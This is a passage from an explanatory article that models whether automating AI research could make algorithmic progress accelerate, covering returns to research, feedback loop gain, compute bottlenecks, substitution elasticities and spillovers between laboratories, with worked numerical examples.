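There may also be a selection effect, because the fields that attract studies of progress are probably disproportionately those that improve faster. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of many families of algorithms over several decades, which found that close to half had barely improved on very large problems. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled in less than a year. Some of the families that barely improved may already have been close to the best possible algorithm, in which case further research would have had almost no return.

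### Estimates for language models

Language models are more relevant, since they are the most likely basis for automated AI research. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate by Epoch AI that their training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months, though some of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months for both kinds of efficiency and conclude that software efficiency is probably growing faster than the number of researchers. In their model, this means r is above 1, so fully automated AI research would accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips.

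The conclusion depends heavily on both growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025, doubling every 8 to 12 months. Dividing these doubling times by Epoch AI's interval for the doubling time of training efficiency gives an r between about 0.5 and 2.4. The real uncertainty is probably wider, because the two datasets cover different years and total staff is a poor measure of the number of researchers.

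Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, reach a similar conclusion for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above the threshold of 1, but the estimates fall on both sides of it, and the measures of research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calibrated r at about 1. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Their measure of effort includes both compute and people, each weighted by its share of spending. Their efficiency figure is close to Epoch AI's 8-month doubling time (2.8-fold growth a year), so the calibration is not an independent check on the evidence that Eth and Davidson used.

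Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of efficiency growth. The table shows the value of r each would give if research effort still tripled every year. "Pretraining" is the main phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

| Annual growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining at small scale | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | pretraining at the largest scale | 0.83 |
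| 3-fold | pretraining | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | all software improvements | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | all software improvements | 2.10 |

Research effort may no longer be tripling either. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use accounted for 5 per cent of research spending and kept growing at that pace, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year. With efficiency still tripling, the ratio would fall to 0.73. This drop would not mean returns had fallen, because a sudden increase in effort breaks the assumption of steady growth and efficiency might take time to respond.

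### Did growing compute do part of the work?

The main objection to high estimates of r is that researchers also had more and more compute for experiments over the same period. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may have missed this input. If compute contributed to the progress, dividing efficiency growth by growth in the number of researchers attributes too much of it to the researchers. A fixed stock of chips would then support less progress than the historical ratio implies.

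To see the size of the error, add experimental compute, E, to Jones's equation with an exponent μ:

dA/dt = δL^λE^μA^(1−β)

In steady growth, the measured ratio g_A/g_L is now

λ/β + (μ/β) × (g_E/g_L)

where g_E is the growth rate of experimental compute. If researchers, compute and efficiency all triple every year, the ratio is 1. But if λ and μ are equal, the return to researchers alone is only 0.5. Once AI does the research on a fixed supply of experimental compute, p is below 1 and growth slows.

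Even a modest role for compute could change the result. For computer vision, the ratio is 1.45. If experimental compute grew fourfold a year, near the lower end of estimates for training compute since 2010, the return to researchers alone would fall to about 1 with μ only a fifth as large as λ, and to less than 0.5 with the two exponents equal.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If an experiment requires half as much compute after A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many. In the equation, E then grows in proportion to A, as AI labour does, and p becomes 1 + λ + μ − β. The threshold now depends on (λ + μ)/β. In the example with everything tripling, this ratio is 1 again instead of 0.5.

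Whether this reply succeeds depends on how researchers have to test new ideas. If an idea only has to work on a model of fixed ability, experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If researchers have to test it in a training run that uses, say, a tenth of the compute of the largest models, then on a fixed stock of chips they can run no more tests than before, however efficient the software becomes. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the compute needed for experiments grows with the compute used for training.

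Eth and Davidson give two more reasons to think the loop could be stronger than the efficiency data suggest. First, efficiency measures leave out many gains in capability, such as training a language model to work as a helpful assistant, and they think these may matter more than doing the same task with less compute. This suggests that r is underestimated. Second, hardware would probably keep improving after automation, which would add another source of growth without changing r.

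Cunningham and colleagues include compute in research effort, so they don't credit all the progress to people. But their r of about 1 is the return when people and compute grow together, so it doesn't show what AI labour could achieve without more compute. That also depends on how easily labour can substitute for experiments.

### A burst of progress with r below 1

If r is below 1, growth eventually slows, but automation could still cause a large burst of progress first. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI systems can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. That increase in research effort speeds up progress immediately, whatever the value of r, and diminishing returns then gradually slow it again.

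Suppose A doubles once a year before automation, with growing human effort keeping that pace steady. Automation then multiplies research labour by ten overnight, and afterwards labour grows only as software becomes more efficient. If λ is 0.7, the growth rate of A immediately rises fivefold. The table shows how many times A doubles in each of the following years. Because A used to double once a year, each entry is also the number of years the same progress would have taken at the old pace.

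| r | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.1 | 5.7 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| 1.4 | 8.6 | infinite after 17 months | – |

With r = 0.7, growth slows continuously after the initial jump and returns to one doubling a year in just under four years. By then, A has doubled almost eight times instead of four. Even with this slowdown, society would have to adapt to almost three and a half years of progress in the first year.

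The size of the jump can matter more than r in the short run. If automation multiplied labour by 100 instead of ten, the first year would bring 8.8 doublings even with r = 0.7, slightly more than the 8.6 in the table for r = 1.4. With no jump and r = 0.7, the first year would bring only 0.9 doublings, because AI labour would not grow fast enough to replace the growth in human effort that had kept the old pace steady.

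These figures probably overstate how sudden the burst would be, because they assume that AI takes over all of AI research at once. Ord notes that Davidson and Houlden (2025) instead model a mixture of human and AI labour, with the AI share rising as AI becomes more efficient. A gradual handover would spread the increase in labour over more time. With r below 1, it would also lower the peak, because researchers would have used up some of the easier ideas before AI took over the last of the work.

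## How is the strength of the whole feedback loop calculated?

The returns to research, r, are enough to predict acceleration only if AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, a gain in software efficiency has to pass through several stages before it speeds up further research, and its effect can shrink at each stage. Cunningham and colleagues model these stages separately and then combine them.

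In their baseline model, better algorithms (A) make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems (C) help researchers find better algorithms. The number of human researchers and the compute for training stay fixed. A affects its own rate of improvement, dA/dt, in two ways. The direct effect occurs because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. Its elasticity is called the self-feedback and equals 1 − β in Jones's equation. The indirect effect occurs through C, and its elasticity is called the core feedback.

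Elasticities multiply along a route. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in A raises C by 4 per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in C raises the speed of improvement by 0.3 per cent. The core feedback is then 4 × 0.3, or 1.2. Both routes act at once, so their effects add up, and the total is the feedback exponent:

p = self-feedback + core feedback

Acceleration is self-sustaining when p is above 1. If the self-feedback is −0.5 and the core feedback is 1.2, p is 0.7 and growth slows. If the core feedback is 1.8 instead, p is 1.3 and growth accelerates.

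The loop gain, G, expresses the same result as a ratio. For the growth rate to stay constant, the speed of improvement has to rise by 1 per cent whenever A does. If the self-feedback lowers the speed by 0.5 per cent, the core feedback has to supply 1.5 per cent. That 1.5 is the drag from ideas getting harder to find, and G is the fraction of it that the core feedback offsets:

G = core feedback / (1 − self-feedback)

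The table keeps the self-feedback at −0.5 and all outside inputs fixed.

| Core feedback | p | G | Growth rate after each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | falls by 65 per cent |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | falls by 19 per cent |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | stays constant |
| 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | rises by 23 per cent |

As long as the self-feedback is below 1, G and p cross 1 together.

A loop gain (G) below 1 can still make progress much faster. Suppose growth in human research effort alone would sustain growth in A of 10 per cent a year. If G is 0.8, the first round of feedback adds 8 percentage points, the next adds 6.4, and so on, and the total approaches 50 per cent a year. If G is 0.9, it approaches 100 per cent. In general, the feedback multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1 − G). A gain that stays below 1 therefore limits the growth rate, but the limit may be many times the rate that people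 could sustain alone.

### Three links in the loop

The hardest step to measure is the one from capability to faster improvement. Cunningham and colleagues split it in two by treating human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments as parts of a single quantity, research effort. A more capable AI system raises research effort, and more effort raises the speed of improvement with an elasticity of λ, as in Jones's equation. The core feedback is now a product of three elasticities, and dividing it by β gives

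G = (λ/β) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency)

The first factor, λ/β, is r.

In the earlier example, β is 1.5. Suppose λ is 0.75, so r is 0.5, and a 1 per cent rise in efficiency still raises capability by 4 per cent. If each 1 per cent rise in capability adds 0.4 per cent to research effort, G is 0.5 × 0.4 × 4, or 0.8. If it adds 0.6 per cent, G is 1.2. The loop is then above the threshold, although r is still 0.5, because a 1 per cent gain in efficiency now produces a 2.4 per cent gain in research effort.

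Under this formula, the choice of capability scale doesn't affect G. If researchers replaced C with its square, the response of capability to efficiency would double and the response of effort to capability would halve, so the two changes would cancel.

The single measure of effort depends on the strong assumption that all kinds of research effort make equally good use of past discoveries. This assumption allows Cunningham and colleagues to estimate r from a period when people did most of the research and apply it to AI. But they note that autonomous work on optimising algorithms may quickly hit diminishing returns. If AI systems exhaust the improvements within their reach faster than people did, the historical r is too high for them.

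### When r is enough

If AI does all the research and a 1 per cent gain in efficiency yields 1 per cent more research effort, the second and third factors multiply to 1, so G equals r. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also apply the threshold r = 1 to full automation, and add that progress accelerates only while r stays above 1.

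When research is only partly automated, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using the research budget to estimate how much AI labour contributes. A company that minimises its costs divides its spending so that another dollar would bring the same gain on any input. An input's share of spending then equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. If AI labour takes 20 per cent of the budget, 1 per cent more of it raises research effort by 0.2 per cent. If the only effect of an efficiency gain were to make AI labour 1 per cent more plentiful, G would be 0.2r. With an r of 1.4, G would be 0.28, and growth would accelerate only if AI's share of the budget exceeded 71 per cent.

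More capable systems can also do better research, and a count of copies doesn't measure this. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the compute that runs AI researchers by C^γ, where γ measures how much capability is worth relative to the number of copies. The response of research effort to capability is then γ times AI's share of spending. That share may be a poor guide while AI is changing quickly, because it reflects what a company believes AI labour is worth, and budgets can lag behind new models.

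*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* raises a more basic objection to counting researchers. If numbers could always replace ability, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That seems implausible, so a large supply of AI labour may contribute little if it cannot do the hardest parts of the work.

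### Feedback through revenue and compute

The calculation so far has held compute fixed, but better AI systems can bring in money that pays for more compute, which raises capability further. Cunningham and colleagues let data accumulate alongside A, as well as compute for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers. With several quantities growing at once, a single product of elasticities no longer measures the strength of the whole loop.

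Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a general condition for such networks. Its ingredients form a matrix, a grid of numbers in which each entry gives the percentage by which 1 per cent more of one quantity speeds up the growth of another. Here is a small version with only efficiency (A) and training compute (T):

| | 1 per cent more A | 1 per cent more T |
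|---|---|---|
| Speed at which A rises | +0.7 per cent | +1.2 per cent |
| Speed at which T rises | +e per cent | +e per cent |

The total of 0.7 comes from the first example, where self-feedback is −0.5 and core feedback is 1.2. Extra training compute is assumed to raise capability exactly as extra efficiency does, so 1 per cent more of it also speeds up research by 1.2 per cent, but it doesn't use up any ideas. The letter e stands for the extra revenue from 1 per cent more training compute or efficiency, and the company spends a constant fraction of revenue on chips.

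If e is 0.2 and A rises by 4 per cent and T by 1 per cent, A's speed rises by 4 × 0.7 + 1.2, or 4 per cent, and T's speed rises by 5 × 0.2, or 1 per cent. Each speed has risen as much as its level, so both growth rates stay the same. The matrix returns this mix of increases unchanged, which means that it has an eigenvalue of 1. The largest eigenvalue, called the dominant eigenvalue, replaces p in the test for acceleration. It is 0.7 when e is zero, 0.86 when e is 0.1 and 1.13 when e is 0.3.

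Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a sum of three terms. The first is G, the strength of the software loop, which is 0.8 in this example. The second is the strength of the loop in which revenue buys training compute or data, which here equals e. Growth accelerates when 0.8 + e exceeds 1, so a fairly weak economic loop, with e just above 0.2, is enough.

The third term covers revenue that buys compute for research. If 1 per cent more compute for experiments and AI researchers speeds up improvement by 0.75 per cent, this term is 0.75e/1.5, or half of e, and growth accelerates once e exceeds 0.13. In principle, the second loop could also accelerate growth alone, with no improvement in algorithms, if 1 per cent more training compute brought in enough revenue to raise spending on compute by more than 1 per cent.

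Davidson and colleagues put the economic loop into a model of the whole economy, in which research in one sector also makes research in others more productive. Better software can help hardware research, for instance. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that growth is explosive if every dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. The simulation shows that the technological and economic loops can together be strong enough to produce a singularity, but this requires their combined strength to persist at levels of technology far beyond the data.

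For a single AI company, "output" can mean revenue. A company that earns more can usually buy more chips at the going price. If the whole industry tries to buy more at once, the price may rise, and the same percentage gain in revenue then yields a smaller percentage gain in compute.

Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenues have grown about threefold a year, but that outside investors fund most of their spending. The relevant elasticity for a company is therefore how much its budget grows when capability improves, whether the money comes from customers or investors. Investors respond to expectations, so budgets can grow before capability does, or shrink while it is still rising.

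The economic loop is also slower. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved AI system in its research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A dominant eigenvalue above 1 shows that growth will accelerate if the elasticities hold, but it does not show when.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev arrives at a similar threshold by following what happens to a small improvement. Epidemiologists use a reproduction number for the average number of new infections that each case causes. Burtsev's version compares the further progress that an improvement makes possible with the progress lost because research has become harder:

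reproduction number = χa / frontier hardening

Here, *a* is the proportional gain in research productivity from a small gain in capability if nothing holds it back. Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment to reach the next system. Frontier hardening, which Burtsev writes as σ, is the rate at which further improvement gets harder as capability rises.

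If we measure capability by the logarithm of A and use Jones's equation, frontier hardening equals β and the core feedback equals χa. The reproduction number is then exactly G. For example, if a is 2.4, χ is 0.5 and β is 1.5, the reproduction number is 0.8.

Separating χ from a is useful because a company can strengthen the loop without building a smarter model. If better testing raised χ from 0.5 to 0.75 in this example, the reproduction number would rise from 0.8 to 1.2. A loop that includes people can still have a high χ if they check and integrate the AI's work efficiently. Even a highly autonomous system has a low χ if most of its output fails evaluation.

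In Burtsev's basic model, extra spending speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number. Spending multiplies the entire rate of progress, so doubling spending doubles both the gains coming back through the loop and the rate at which the company uses up easy ideas, leaving their ratio the same.

A lucky discovery might put a company slightly ahead of its expected path while its capability is rising by one unit a year. If we ignore the delay before gains return, the extra lead would change as follows over the next year.

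| Reproduction number | Change in the lead at normal spending | Change at double spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −26 per cent | −45 per cent |
| 1.2 | +35 per cent | +82 per cent |

Doubling the budget speeds up the process whether or not the feedback loop sustains itself. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop, since a very large budget could also produce it.

There are two exceptions. Extra compute may let a company test more of the AI's ideas, which raises χ. If the budget grows because AI has become more capable, the spending is part of the feedback and belongs in the matrix with the other economic loops.

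### Spillovers between laboratories

Improvements also pass from one laboratory to another through published research, shared software and people changing jobs. Burtsev describes this with another matrix, whose entries are the gains that each laboratory passes on to itself and to the others. Suppose each of two laboratories has an internal reproduction number of 0.7 and passes on 0.4 to the other. If both make a gain of one unit, each receives 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's in the next round, or 1.1 in total. The dominant eigenvalue is therefore 1.1, so the pair is above the threshold although neither laboratory would be on its own.

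The same happens if only one laboratory makes the first gain. After one round it has 0.7 and its rival has 0.4. After two rounds they have 0.65 and 0.56, a total of 1.21. After ten rounds the total is about 2.6, compared with 0.03 for an isolated laboratory.

However, transfers between the two laboratories raise the dominant eigenvalue only if they run in both directions. If the first laboratory passes on 0.4 but receives nothing, the eigenvalue remains 0.7, however much the second one benefits. With internal values of 0.7, the pair reaches the threshold when the two transfers multiply to 0.09, such as 0.3 in each direction, or 0.9 one way and 0.1 the other, and exceeds it when the product is larger. A company that measured only its own internal loop could therefore report a safe value while the industry was accelerating.

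Burtsev's simulations compare an open group of three laboratories with a closed one. He sets two levels, called AGI and ASI, at 50 and 80 per cent of the way to the model's ceiling. The open group takes 2.8 years to get from AGI to ASI and the closed group takes 6.1, although the open group's research effort is 20 per cent lower. A third scenario, with rival blocs and 50 per cent more effort than the open group, reaches AGI first but then takes about 4.5 years to reach ASI. The parameters are invented, and the scenarios also differ in how long gains take to feed back, so they don't isolate the effect of openness. They do show that total spending can be a poor guide to the strength of feedback across an industry.

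### Acceleration in easily checked tasks

AI systems could improve much faster at optimising algorithms than at other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide capability into a narrow kind, which feeds back into AI research, and a broad kind, which determines the effect on the economy, and include only the narrow kind in G.

AI research may suit this loop unusually well because it offers quick and clear feedback. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can make a change, observe the result and learn which changes speed up their own progress. Progress in biology, by contrast, may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a narrow acceleration could extend to much of mathematics and software, where answers are also easy to check.

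If efficiency accelerates, broad capability does too unless its response to efficiency gains weakens fast enough to offset the acceleration. Suppose G is 1.2 and p is 1.3, so the growth rate of A rises by 23 per cent with each doubling of A. If a given percentage gain in A always produces the same percentage gain in broad capability, the growth rate of broad capability also rises by 23 per cent. If that response weakens by more than 19 per cent with each doubling, the growth rate of broad capability falls.

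Broad capability can stay bounded even when efficiency, A, grows without limit. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in A initially raises broad capability by 1 per cent, and this response halves each time A doubles. Broad capability then never exceeds about 2.7 times its starting level, even though A reaches infinity in finite time.

In practice, narrow and broad acceleration are unlikely to be so clearly separate. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while trying to improve its benchmark scores, discovers how models can learn from very little data and keep learning after release. That discovery would help in many other fields, so a narrow acceleration could become a broad one, and measurements from before the discovery might not predict the change.

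### How long does a value of G last?

G depends on elasticities measured at the current level of A, so it tests only whether growth is accelerating at that level. Like any measurement over a finite range of A, it doesn't establish a lasting bound if its value today is 0.8, or a singularity if its value is 1.2.

A bottleneck inside the software can lower G quickly. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed for training, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement in that process raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and even unlimited further improvement could only double overall efficiency from its starting level. After the tenfold improvement, the second process accounts for 9 per cent of the compute instead of 50, so a further 1 per cent improvement in it raises overall efficiency by less than a fifth as much as before. If nothing else changes, the core feedback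 falls by the same proportion. Cunningham and colleagues give this as one cause of a growth spurt. Another is an algorithm with little room for improvement, such as code that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can only double its efficiency.

Work that only people can do may have a similar effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI research as many tasks that must all be done, only some of which AI can do. Better software makes AI labour more plentiful and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Each effect has its own rate of return, and in the long run the smaller rate replaces G.

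The current value of G could mislead, because it doesn't show how fast automation will spread through the remaining tasks. Suppose that AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and supplies nine times as much labour as people do. Let λ be 1 and β be 0.5, let AI labour grow in proportion to A, and let the elasticity of substitution between tasks (how easily more of one makes up for less of another) be 0.5. G then starts at 1.8. If each doubling of A shrinks the human share of tasks by 7 per cent, G falls below 1 after A has risen about thirtyfold, when AI can do 93 per cent of the tasks, and eventually approaches 0.4. If each doubling instead shrinks the human share by 19 per cent, G approaches 1.2 and the acceleration lasts.

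A detailed model like this needs more assumptions, including that these rates stay constant as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues need fewer because they measure the overall elasticities without explaining where they come from, but they have little basis for predicting how those elasticities will change.

G can also rise. Cunningham and colleagues think research effort is probably becoming more responsive to capability, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of the researchers behind the model, writing for METR, call the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress its most uncertain relationship. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration die out, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

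## Can scarce compute, data or energy supply the limit?

Feedback weakens if some part of AI research fails to speed up with the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 per cent of the work instantaneous. The other 20 days remain, so speeding up that 80 per cent can make the project at most five times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold speed-up of the automated work, which cuts the project to 28 days and makes it about 3.6 times faster.

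Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent in which Gemini language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. The agent sped up a kernel (a small, heavily used piece of code) for multiplying matrices by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 5 per cent of training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that.

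If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, it rises by 1 per cent about every three days, so one such kernel contributes little. An agent could still combine many small gains, and Google DeepMind reports several others, including a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. But a component's share of the total cost limits how much improving it can save.

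### How easily can one input replace another?

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can make up for the slow part. In research, something often can. If compute for experiments is scarce, researchers can spend more time choosing which experiments to run. Economists describe this flexibility with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

R = [aE^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

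Here R is research effort, E is compute for experiments, L is human and AI labour, and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of labour to compute by σ per cent. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes E^a × L^(1−a).

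The table shows research effort when compute stays at 1, labour rises from 1, and both have equal weight.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1 million | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | about 250,000 | no limit |

The scarcest input eventually limits progress if σ is below 1, whereas enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute if σ is above 1. But when σ is only slightly below 1, the limit can be very high. In this example, research effort can rise 512-fold when σ is 0.9 and more than 500,000-fold when it is 0.95.

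Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ affects a loop where AI can fully replace human researchers but the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when the returns to research, r, exceed 1, as in the model without experiments. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1−a), which is 2 when labour and compute have equal weight. If σ is below 1, research effort has a maximum, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as A rises. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because even a fixed team of human researchers would then cause an explosion.

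A maximum on research effort does not cap A. If σ is 0.8, effort can rise at most 16-fold. If λ is 0.7, that rise makes improvement up to seven times faster at any given level of A. Diminishing returns then slow A's growth rate, but A keeps rising.

Company budgets are one way to measure σ. As labour gets cheaper, its share of spending falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. In the table's example, a tenfold increase in labour takes its share from 50 per cent to 9 per cent when σ is 0.5, and to 76 per cent when σ is 2. Labour's share is also the elasticity of research effort to labour, so it enters directly into the loop gain, G. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models, which fits a σ above 1. But that share would also have risen if the models had become able to do more kinds of work.

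### Essential tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. It builds on the economist William Baumol's observation, known as the cost disease, that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while sectors with slow productivity growth take up more of it. Essential sectors that are hard to improve therefore come to limit overall growth. In the paper's model, AI could replace people in producing ideas and in principle cause a singularity. But if some essential tasks are hard to automate, they limit overall growth, however productive machines become at other tasks.

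How much the tasks that only people can do hold back research depends on σ, which now measures substitution between tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows that if only people can do a fraction h of the tasks in AI research, unlimited AI labour on the rest raises research effort to at most h^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the same people could achieve alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
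|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 5 | 25 | 3,125 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99 per cent | 100 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

The σ = 0 column corresponds to Amdahl's law, where research needs every task in fixed proportion. When tasks can substitute for one another more easily, the same human bottleneck allows far more progress.

The human share can also shrink while the loop runs. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts two recent models. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a σ below 1 slows growth because human labour improves slowly. Davidson and colleagues find that a singularity is possible despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

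In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli estimates whether automation is spreading that fast. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he uses the lengths of the 96 tasks METR uses to measure time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.

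In the model, growth accelerates if two rates of return both exceed 1. The return on capability, which measures how fast the human bottleneck recedes, is 3.45 in the baseline, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. That estimate uses a σ of 0.61, but the return would still exceed 1 with σ at zero, at about 1.35. The return on efficiency, which measures how fast AI labour grows on a fixed stock of chips, is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

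Software efficiency is therefore a more likely bottleneck than the range of tasks AI can do. If AI learns to do more tasks but software does not become more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. For example, if the available AI labour is equivalent to nine times the human workforce, total research effort cannot exceed ten times what people achieve alone, even if AI can do every task.

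Both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of the model's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear success criteria, so they may make the human bottleneck appear to shrink faster than it does in research as a whole.

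In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economy-wide data. He saw the key question as how well information can substitute for conventional inputs, and his tests suggested that a singularity was not near. His data predate the current generation of AI models. Economy-wide figures could also miss an acceleration within AI research until its products had spread widely, because the field employs a tiny share of the workforce.

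### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ between labour and compute inside AI companies by comparing each company's research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. If compute becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using about 31 per cent more of it per employee, σ is about 2.6. The data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, and run to 2024, which gives fewer than 30 yearly observations.

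That is close to their result when they treat compute itself as the input, a σ of 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34. However, a growing company may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about its largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimate σ with the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train models. This estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

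The same purchases can produce opposite answers, depending on whether σ is measured in compute or in near-frontier experiments. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and a company buys six times as much compute per employee. Measured in compute, σ is about 2.6. But if the company's largest training runs have also become ten times as big, a near-frontier experiment now costs five times as much, and the company can run 40 per cent fewer per employee. Measured in these experiments, σ is about 0.3.

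The compute version has better data. But adding the size of training runs to the regression changes σ drastically, which should not happen if that version is correct.

The data on research compute are especially weak. Based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assume that every company used one-third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Their estimates would not change if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time. The assumption also fixes each company's number of near-frontier experiments, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs.

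Whitfill and Wu report that their robustness checks give qualitatively similar results. For the compute version, σ is 2.3 with DeepMind's data alone and 1.5 with data from 2020 onwards. But a different way of calculating the price of compute lowers σ to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, though the margin of error includes 1. The four companies were also all scaling up rapidly for many reasons, so their response to prices is hard to isolate.

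The main uncertainty is how small an experiment can be and still be informative. If a test at one-thousandth of full size predicts the result at full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. A constant advantage like this doesn't affect whether growth accelerates. But if AI systems learned to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests, the supply of useful experiments could grow without new chips. Historical data on human researchers can't show whether AI will learn to do this.

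Compute could also limit how much better algorithms help once researchers have found them. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones. In an extreme case they describe, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect unless T also grows. They add that companies may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected to keep scaling up. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might look for different ones.

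### Growth spurts

In the earlier example of a bottleneck inside the software, AI could improve only one of two processes that training requires. Because the compute they use adds up, overall efficiency is

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If AI improves only A₂, A can never exceed A₁. The loop may still accelerate for a while, especially if A₂ accounts for most of the cost at the start.

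For example, fix A₁ at 100 and let A start at 1, so that the process AI can improve uses 99 per cent of the compute. Let a 1 per cent rise in A₂ raise its own speed of improvement by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in A raise that speed by another 1 per cent. If A initially grows at 100 per cent a year, it follows this path:

| A | Time | Growth rate of A per year | Share of compute used by the process AI can improve |
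|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 100 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 274 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 25 | 1.7 years | 330 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 50 | 1.9 years | 254 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 90 | 2.5 years | 30 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 99 | 3.9 years | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |

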